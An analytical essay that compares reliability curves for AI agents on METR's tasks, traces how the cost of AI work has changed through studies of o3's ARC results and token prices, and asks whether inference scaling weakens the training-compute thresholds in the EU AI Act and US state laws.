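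Hamilton's analysis supports a narrower claim than the title of Ord's note, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Across METR's tasks, success falls with length more slowly than the squaring rule predicts. It remains unknown whether an agent halfway through a particular task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start, or whether agents recover badly from mistakes, as Ord suggested earlier. A researcher could test both by recording when each failed run first went wrong.

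### Beyond METR's tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates agents' success rates on real research work inside the company. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Since tasks in the second group are twice as long, the squaring rule predicts 5% and 21% for them. With k = 0.6, the predictions are 11% and 31%, which are much closer to the estimates.

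This is useful evidence from outside METR's suite, but it has the same ambiguity. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, and success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for inference and serving systems. If the longer tasks included more monitoring, the decline with length would look gentler than it is for any one kind of work.

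Length is a poor guide to difficulty in some fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left some benchmarks out of its main analysis because human time and success were so weakly related that a time horizon would be meaningless. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that agents' 80% horizon on real work is far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that it grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. He mainly criticizes forecasts that extend the chart, and his argument is about how long the horizon is on messy work, not how steeply success falls around it.

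### What nobody knows about reliable work

For many uses, an agent that succeeds half the time, or even 80% of the time, is no help unless somebody checks its work. A company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know something like its 99% horizon. The available data provide almost no information about that horizon.

Hamilton found that his Weibull curves fitted better than METR's log-logistic ones for seven models and worse for another seven, and that a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. METR later tested both, along with several other curves, by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and log-logistic did similarly well, but a log-logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, which suggests that many of the apparent differences in shape between models are noise.

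The Weibull and log-logistic curves are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success but diverge at the extremes. The next table compares them for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, using curves with the same slope at the midpoint.

| Model | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 9 min |
| Log-logistic | 1 h 53 min | 43 min | 2 min 24 s |
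| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 31 s |

In this example the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a fifth as long as the log-logistic's. With the curves Hamilton fitted to the data, Ord puts the ratio at one twentieth. Hamilton's post gives gaps of 10 times and 100 times but lists both at 99.9%, so one of the percentages must be a misprint. The ratio can vary this much without affecting how well either curve fits, which matters more than its exact value.

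Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. That preference is hard to rely on for very short tasks. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, people would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. The equivalent log-logistic curve gives less than a second, which is no more believable. Curves fitted to tasks of minutes and hours probably can't describe very easy work, for people or for agents. Ord's larger conclusion, that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain, is better supported.

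Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take a lot of work. METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the other two, since those have grown together. If it does, and the doubling time is four months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about two years after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard rate, but nearly three and a half years after it with k = 0.6.

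### The cost of one success

If attempts are independent and a checker can recognise a correct result, the average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by the success rate. The three curves therefore imply very different costs for tasks beyond the 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| T50 | 2 attempts | 2 | 2 |
| Twice T50 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
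| Four times T50 | 16 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Eight times T50 | 256 | 11 | 6.6 |

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and costs $5 for each hour of task length, whether or not it succeeds. A company wants it to do an eight-hour task that a person would do for $800. Each attempt costs $40, so a success costs $640 on average under a constant hazard rate and about $200 with k = 0.6. Either way, the agent is cheaper than the person.

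Now suppose that somebody must spend an hour, at $100, checking each attempt. Every attempt then costs $140, and a success costs $2,240 under the constant rate but about $690 with k = 0.6. Whether the company should use the agent at all now depends on which curve is right. Checking accounts for most of the expense in both cases, so a cheaper model would help only a little, whereas an automatic test would help a great deal. This favours programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can do the checking. Ord has published separate figures on how agents' cost per hour has changed over time.

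Repeated attempts are not independent, though, because agents fail some tasks every time. An agent might face three tasks near its 50% horizon, one that it always solves, one that it never solves, and one that it solves half the time. This is roughly the pattern METR found with GPT-5. The first round takes an average of two attempts for each success, as the formula predicts. If the company then retries only the failures, the second round takes an average of six attempts for each new success, and the third takes ten. With independent attempts at 50%, the average would stay at two in every round. Epoch AI had the same experience with Astra on the Erdős conjectures, where most of the money went on problems it never solved. A company could save much of this expense if it knew in advance which tasks were hopeless, but it can't tell that from a task's length.

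## Whether the cost of AI work is falling or rising

The cost of a success depends on the cost of each attempt and the number of attempts the agent needs. The price of attempting a fixed task has fallen since 2023, although researchers disagree widely about how fast. But the price of attempting the hardest task that the newest agent can manage has probably risen.

### Ord's forecast for o3

Ord's January 2025 essay on log-x charts contains a forecast that outsiders can now check. His best guess was that in less than six years AI systems would beat 88% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC Prize's puzzles, at human-level cost. A preview of OpenAI's o3, on its high-compute setting, had just scored 88% at about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. Ord combined Epoch AI's figure of a threefold yearly saving from better algorithms with a yearly gain of about 1.4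 times in compute per dollar. Together they lower costs about fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold over five years, so he thought OpenAI had shown early what would be affordable in 2030.

He acknowledged that the factor of 3 was uncertain and came from training, so inference might improve faster or slower. He also acknowledged that algorithms can't improve for ever, though he guessed that more than three orders of magnitude of improvement remained.

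ARC Prize then changed its estimate of o3's cost twice. OpenAI had not yet priced the model, so in March 2025 ARC Prize used the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop thought this was a closer comparison but warned that it was "still a proxy". In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The current figures are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

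| Estimate | Cheaper setting, per puzzle | High setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025, at o1-pro's price | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025, at o3-pro's price | $26 | $4,560 |

Only the assumed price per token changed, not the number of tokens o3 wrote. The second change also undermines a conclusion Ord drew from the first. When the cheaper setting seemed to cost $200, Ord (2025) wrote that o3 was barely above the trend for o1 and that he was less impressed than before. At $26, o3 regains most of the advantage he saw in January. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the public training set and has not published a result without that training, so some of the advantage may come from training on similar puzzles.

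The high setting was also an odd basis for a price estimate. On the cheaper setting, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7%. On the high setting, it made 1,024 attempts, used 172 times the compute and scored 87.5%. Ord calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle on the high setting, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His ten-year-old could solve each puzzle in about four minutes. OpenAI never sold this system. The Decoder reported that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% on its low setting.

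Google's models reached the preview's scores much sooner than Ord expected. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives 75% at $0.49 a puzzle for Gemini 3 Pro, and 87.5% at a presumed $44 for Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview. Gemini 3.1 Pro, available by March 2026, scored 98% at $0.52. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that ARC Prize verified this result. The model scored higher than o3 had, at about a tenth of the roughly $5 a puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

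Ord's forecast of less than six years was literally right, but the price drop took only about fifteen months. The price fell by a factor of about 5,800 from the $3,000 he used, or 8,800 from ARC Prize's current figure. If the price had fallen fourfold a year, either drop would have taken more than six years.

The drop is partly due to an inflated starting price, because few buyers would pay for 1,024 attempts. But measured from the cheaper setting, the price of a 75% score still fell about fiftyfold in eleven months. The benchmark was probably unusual. ARC Prize noted in December 2024 that a large ensemble of cheap contest programs could already score 81% on another private set of its puzzles, so the puzzles did not inherently require expensive reasoning. Developers also had a strong reason to train on similar puzzles once o3's score had made the benchmark famous.

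Later results suggest that Google's gains extended beyond ARC-AGI-1. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96 a puzzle, while its predecessor scored 31.1%. However, ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, so these results are weak evidence of how fast the price of legal research or software engineering is falling. One benchmark can show that a general rate of price decline may be wrong by a factor of a thousand for a particular task, but it isn't enough to estimate a better general rate.

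### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT looked for a general rate at which the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. This gives the cost of running the whole benchmark, so it accounts for models whose tokens are cheap but which use many more of them.

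Their main results include a model only if, when it appeared, no earlier model had both a higher score and a lower price. The last column adds the models this rule excludes.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, good buys only | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
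| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified comes from 13 price points, and its interval includes a price rise. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, but the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Prices fell fastest for newly reached abilities, which may help explain why they fell so quickly on ARC-AGI-1.

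To separate technical progress from price competition, the MIT researchers looked only at open-weight models. Any hosting company can run these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the computing. Those prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the AIME practice test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms accounted for a fall of about threefold a year. These rates are almost exactly what Ord assumed in January 2025. His hardware figure looks slightly cautious, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. His fourfold rate was therefore a reasonable average for AI prices, but he was wrong to apply it to a result with a very high starting price.

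A study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), found a much slower fall. Zhu built a price index of the kind statistical offices use for computers, from 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. By the usual method, which follows each product's own price from month to month, tokens became only about 7% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies seldom cut a model's price after launch. Instead, they release more capable models at similar prices.

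To capture this, Zhu first combined each model's scores into a single measure of capability, and then fitted the equation

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

The coefficient β is how much more buyers pay for greater capability. The change in the month effect shows how the price of a model of fixed capability changes over time. On this measure, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave falls of between 29% and 59%. A 40% fall is a decrease by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5 to 10 in the MIT study.

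Much of the gap comes from which prices each study counts. Zhu's index weights every listing equally, whether or not a careful buyer would choose it, while the MIT study tracks the best deals. For 56 models with 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to many models, Zhu's method gives a roughly sevenfold fall. Weighting those models by the tokens customers bought gives a fall of about 21-fold. Both estimates have wide uncertainty intervals, but they suggest that customers moved quickly to the models that offered the best value.

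The two datasets also cover different periods. Nearly all of Zhu's decline happened in steps in 2025, in the months when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano entered the index. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The MIT data stop in November 2025, so they include the steps but not the flat period. These two differences may not explain everything, because the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability level also fell by only 37% or 57% a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level.

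Zhu also found a problem that could affect both studies. Ten older benchmarks link the capability scores of early and recent models. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that newer models had an unfair advantage, such as answers leaked into their training data, and found signs in six. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one standard correction it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 53% to 30%. If leaked answers raise the scores of cheap new models, a study that relies on single public benchmarks will overstate how fast the price of real ability is falling. The MIT study relies on three such benchmarks.

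Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. The resulting series includes only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI found to be the cheapest way of doing some task. Emberson and Roodman estimated that the price per task had fallen 13-fold each year since 2023, and Epoch AI published this in September 2026 as evidence that AI was getting cheaper faster than any earlier transformative technology. Zhu says the Oxford data cannot test that claim.

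The relevant buyer for Ord's argument needs a particular job done and will switch to whichever model does it most cheaply. The MIT and Epoch AI studies describe that buyer better than Zhu's index does, and they roughly agree with Denain's estimate. Small samples and possible leaks make their figures less certain than they look. The figures also describe prices, which can fall because a company accepts a smaller profit or a loss.

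### Paying for the best model

The MIT researchers found the opposite trend for record-setting models. The cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on that benchmark. They explain that if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The growth rates are rough because there were only seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests.

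Progress also looked slower when the researchers held spending constant. On GPQA Diamond, record scores improved 48% faster than the cost-adjusted scores of good-value models. The gap was only 14% on the mathematics test and 12% on the programming test. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of inference. This fits poorly with Ord's view that reinforcement learning works mainly by letting models make use of longer answers.

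Commercial prices show a similar split. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* found in August 2026 that the leading developers' prices kept falling for cheap and mid-range models, but held steady or fell more slowly for flagships. The last few points of quality are especially expensive. Early in 2026, running the ten benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53, and $547 for the open-weight model GLM-5, which scored 50.

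### Ord's hourly cost

These benchmarks keep the same questions every year, while agents have moved on to longer and longer tasks. To allow for this, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* proposed dividing the cost of running an agent on a task at its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends $20 on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10.

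Since GPT-2 in 2019, models have grown about 4,000-fold in parameters and about 100,000-fold in the number of tokens they generate per task. Better algorithms and chips have offset much of this, but Ord thought the total cost had probably still risen exponentially. That would be harmless if time horizons grew just as fast. If costs grew faster, METR's trend would partly reflect lavish spending. Ord compares that case to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

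Ord asked METR for its costs, but the totals were misleading. METR wants to know the best an agent can do, so it lets each one run until its performance has clearly stopped improving. Sometimes it spends just enough to reach that point, and sometimes many times more. Ord therefore used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, with logarithmic axes, that shows how the time horizons of several agents lengthen as spending per task increases.

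On such a chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a diagonal line with a slope of 1, because doubling both the money and the hours leaves the rate unchanged. Lines further to the left are cheaper. For each agent, Ord drew the leftmost diagonal that still touched its curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Below it, 1% more money buys more than 1% more length, and above it, less. (Ord also describes it as the point where diminishing returns set in. Strictly, the return on an extra dollar starts to fall a little earlier, and the sweet spot is where the average return peaks.)

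The curves flatten beyond the sweet spot. Ord marked a saturation point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admits that this threshold is arbitrary, but METR's headline figures measure something closer to such a point than to the sweet spot.

| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same for longer tasks |
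| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | about $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its final plateau |

On these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. For a task at its full horizon, o3 costs $525 per attempt and fails half the time, while an engineer would charge $180.

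Ord found that agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. He calls the correlation weak but clear. He concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that the cost of reaching each new time horizon was growing exponentially, that the hourly cost was also growing exponentially, and that some models were close to the cost of a person. If so, part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending, and practical uses will fall further behind it.

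Ord also noted that the chart covered only a few models and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's recent models from those of o1. He suspected that the true costs were several times lower. Some curves turned up sharply at the end because certain agents submit an answer only at the last moment, so they must have been making progress while the curve looked flat. He had not calculated trend lines or plotted hourly cost against release date.

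Errors in the estimated prices could be enough to overturn Ord's claim that some models already cost about as much as people. If OpenAI's models cost a quarter as much as estimated, o3 would cost $88 an hour at its limit and GPT-5 $30 an hour on two-hour tasks, both well below the engineer's $120. Ord found some support for lower prices in a later METR chart, which measures spending in tokens instead of dollars and covers more models. The gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller there, although agents with longer horizons still used more tokens.

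The missing release dates are a bigger problem, because Ord's question was how hourly costs change over time. The most expensive model he lists, o3, came out in April 2025, before Grok 4 and GPT-5. Between o3 and GPT-5, the hourly cost near the limit fell from $350 to $120 while the tasks got longer. METR based both models' prices on o1's, so errors in those prices probably explain little of the fall. A correlation between horizon and cost across a handful of models from different companies may reflect how each company prices and trains its models more than any trend.

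### Larger tasks or a larger share of the human cost

Greenblatt counts a rising bill as inference scaling only if the agent's cost rises as a share of what a person would charge. Ord's hourly cost measures nearly the same thing, since the human rate is close to constant. Some progress on Ord's chart is not inference scaling by this definition, at least when models are compared at their sweet spots, where each is cheapest. There, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 both cost $0.40 an hour, a third of 1% of the engineer's rate, although Grok 4 could do much longer tasks. Moving along a single model's curve does count as inference scaling, as when GPT-5 goes from $13 to $120 an hour.

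The MIT result looks worse for Greenblatt. The human price of a GPQA question doesn't depend on the model, so when the record-holder's cost on the same questions rises 3- to 18-fold a year, its share of the human cost rises just as fast. But the shares started out tiny. The median good buy could run the whole GPQA Diamond test for about eight cents. The most expensive runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars, but that is only several dollars for each of its 500 programming problems. Costs can multiply many times from there before they matter, but they can't do so for long. An agent that costs 3% of the human price would cost as much as a person in about three years if its share tripled annually, and in little more than one year at the 18-fold rate.

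Dividing the spending limit on METR's chart by the time horizon is also a flawed way to calculate the hourly cost. The limit is the most an agent may spend on any task, but METR fits the time horizon to results from all its tasks, so successes on very long tasks help to raise it. Suppose an agent does two-hour tasks for $4 each and occasionally succeeds at an eight-hour task for $40, and that its horizon reaches two hours only when those long successes count. The chart then shows a two-hour horizon at a limit of $40, or $20 an hour, although the agent's two-hour tasks cost $2 an hour.

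A reanalysis of METR's public run data suggests that this effect is large. It covers successful runs on tasks close to each model's horizon, with tokens priced at list rates. The typical cost for recent models was about 3% of the human cost, and it did not rise from one leading model to the next. Agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length, so 3% is likely too low for the average task. Including failed attempts raised the figure for o1 and o3, which spent heavily on failed runs, but there was still no upward trend.

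On present evidence, Greenblatt's account of 2025 looks more likely than Ord's. The best agents have become more expensive to run, but mostly because they are doing more work. Ord's argument is stronger near a model's limit, where the last part of its time horizon can cost many times more per hour than the rest.

### Cost data that would decide the matter

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol et al., 2025) proposes a suitable measure, the expected cost of getting one correct result. It compares the cheapest model on this measure with the approximate price of hiring a human expert. For complex quantitative problems, the lowest cost roughly halved every few months over the year studied. Those problems were short questions, and applying the same calculation to METR's tasks would address Ord's question directly.

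To test Ord's claim, METR, or anyone else with its full records, would need to calculate the cost of one success at each model's 50% horizon and plot it against the model's release date. The horizon reportedly doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year, so the data would support Ord only if the cost per success grew faster than that.

The calculation would be only as accurate as the token records it uses. A long-running agent repeatedly rereads its earlier work, and companies charge much less for text that their systems have already processed. The MIT researchers found that this cached text made up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified, and they had no historical prices for it. A cost estimate based on a single token total can therefore be badly wrong for a long task. METR would also have to use the same software around each model, since inefficient software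 can raise the cost as much as an inefficient model. List prices leave out discounts, and only the developers know whether a price covers the cost of the compute.

The most expensive runs are the most likely to be missing from the public record. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and some of the listed costs are provisional. The limit is reasonable for comparing practical systems, but it would exclude a run like o3's on the high setting, which cost $456,000 for 100 puzzles.

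Cost figures for the newest tasks would give the clearest answer. At $120 an hour, an engineer's 40-hour week costs $4,800. An agent that still cost 3% of the human price would attempt a task of that length for about $144, while one at GPT-5's rate on Ord's chart would cost the full $4,800. The two accounts differ by a factor of more than 30, so even rough cost figures for a few dozen runs could distinguish between them.

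## What this means for training-compute thresholds

When a company can improve its model's results by using more compute for each answer, training compute becomes a poorer guide to what the model can do. Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. In February 2025 Ord argued that inference scaling would derail this approach. By October he thought it might undermine the approach but that regulators need not give it up.

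### Why regulators count training compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", which it links to having abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

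Developers can work out training compute in advance, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how. For many standard language models, it is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens uses about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers can also multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of capacity used. One of the Commission's examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days, and 200,000 chips reach it in 28 hours.

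A developer must make this estimate before the main pretraining run starts and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. No benchmark can identify such a model that early. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities but considers it the most suitable one at present.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that training compute correlates with abilities and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommend using it only as a first filter. They say models above the threshold should be examined more closely, including through capability tests, and regulators should use the results to decide which safeguards each model needs.

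### What counts as training

In the EU, developers count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities before deployment. The Commission's instructions don't name reinforcement learning, but they include any compute that directly updates the model's weights, as reinforcement learning does. They also include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. The same reasoning would cover the failed attempts in a reinforcement learning run, though the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

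Developers may leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, publicly available synthetic data and training separate reward models. In distillation, they may also leave out the compute that trained the parent model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 10^24 FLOP to generate answers with it, and trains a smaller model from scratch on those answers with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model trained with five times the threshold. If the company had continued training the large model instead, that model's total would have kept growing, because the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's life.

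Under a looser rule, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that number, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly.

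Much smaller modifications can do so too. Khatri and colleagues estimate that the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into a reasoning model used less than 4% of the base model's pretraining compute. A company that did the same to another company's base model would stay far below the one-third threshold. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet its test and that it may revise the approach.

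California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law doesn't mention synthetic data. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

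New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered some models distilled from a larger one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The legislature has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It did not specify how to treat fine-tuning or synthetic data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

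Under all of these rules, developers count the inference they use to make a model, at least where it forms part of training, but not the inference they use to answer customers. Ord's distinction between inference-during-training and inference-at-deployment therefore matches a legal boundary. For example, 10^25 FLOP used for reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold, but the same amount used to give customers longer answers does not.

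### A 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 model

Ord illustrated the problem in February 2025 with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP, which the law would treat as small because that is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. He wrote that if a user gave it 10,000 times as much inference, it might perform at the level of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

The example depends on how much inference replaces a given amount of training. In February, Ord suggested that each tenfold increase in inference is worth an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) in pretraining. In October, he gave a range of 3 to 10 times the pretraining for ten times the inference. For reinforcement learning, that month he used the estimate that 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the training. If each rate held over the whole range, the results would be as follows.

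| Exchange rate | A 10^24 model with 10,000 times the inference performs like | Extra inference needed to match a 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times inference = 3 times training | 8 × 10^25 | 125 times |
| 1,000 times inference = 100 times training | 5 × 10^26 | 32 times |
| 0.7 of a tenfold step | 6 × 10^26 | 27 times |
| 10 times inference = 10 times training | 10^28 | 10 times |

Ord's 10^27 is thus within the range, but a little more than his usual rates imply. The table also suggests that his example assumes a larger jump than it needs. At most of these rates, about 30 times the inference is enough to raise a 10^24 model's effective training compute to the EU's 10^25 threshold, and the first reasoning models already generated that much more text than their base models. Ho and Berg also estimate that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute. A single tenfold jump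 therefore has reasonable support, but Ord's example needs three.

A 10,000-fold increase would also be practical only for certain uses. By the simplified formula in Ord's appendix, a model trained with 10^24 operations might have about 3 × 10^11 parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 3 × 10^14 operations. With 10,000 times as much inference, each answer would take ten million tokens and 3 × 10^18 operations. A thousand such answers would use 3 × 10^21 operations, or 0.3% of the model's training compute. After about 300 million answers, the extra inference would have used as much compute as training a 10^27 model. A company with many customers has little reason to avoid the threshold this way, but someone who needs a few very good answers might do so. Ord expected the threat to begin with a small number of important tasks, where a user might scale inference up by as much as 100,000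 times.

### How far the exchange holds

The rates in the table come from trades over much shorter ranges. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examined several techniques for saving compute at one stage by using more at the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives that paper's rule of thumb as a saving of about one order of magnitude per technique. One technique could therefore make a 10^24 model roughly equivalent to a 10^25 one. Reaching 10^27 would require three techniques whose gains fully add up, or one that works much better than those studied. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* also limits the trade to "often a few orders of magnitude", beyond which the returns diminish.

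Ord acknowledged these plateaus in both versions. In February he wrote that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference might be unable to use most of it. He thought developers were quickly overcoming the problem, and cited OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute per puzzle as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that one model can use a 10,000-fold increase. The two settings of o3 itself differed only 172-fold in compute.

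*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) reports a test on many more models, combining published benchmark runs with estimates of each model's training compute. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For each range of training compute, Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use.

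On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 output tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference in exchange for one of training, which is the inverse of Ord's 0.7 rule. But the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so inference looks like a somewhat better substitute for training than that rate suggests. With four orders of magnitude more inference, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 7 × 10^26 at the rate of 1.4, or about 3 × 10^27 at the rate of 1.16. The measured exchange rate therefore supports Ord's example.

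In every period examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, which counts against the example. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given level of token use. Ruiloba Portilla concludes from these results that training compute limits what inference can achieve, and that thresholds remain useful.

The ceiling is less certain than the exchange rate. Each average mixes different models, and a run that uses many tokens may come from an inefficient model, so a curve that flattens across models doesn't prove that the best model at 10^24 would stop improving if it used more tokens. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, which is one of the easiest ways to use thousands of times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this omission, and also that most developers of closed models have not disclosed their training compute.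 The number of tokens at which the best scores occurred has grown over time on most of the benchmarks, so the ceiling may rise.

### Large models benefit as well

A 10^27 model should stay ahead of the 10^24 model if its developer gives it the same extra inference. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every level of token use. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. Each of these estimates comes from only two reasoning settings, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

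The purpose of the threshold determines whether it matters that large models stay ahead. A regulator who wants to find the most advanced models can still use training compute, because inference improves models across the field. The EU's definition targets these models, and the European Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time.

A regulator who wants to find every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon needs to identify models above a fixed level of ability. Inference scaling is a serious problem for this regulator because a model can cross that level without any change in its training compute, no matter how many better models exist.

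Better algorithms cause the same problem more slowly. At Ord's figure of a threefold saving each year, developers need about two years to match a 10^25 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made a similar objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so policymakers who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds then in use were short-sighted and likely to fail.

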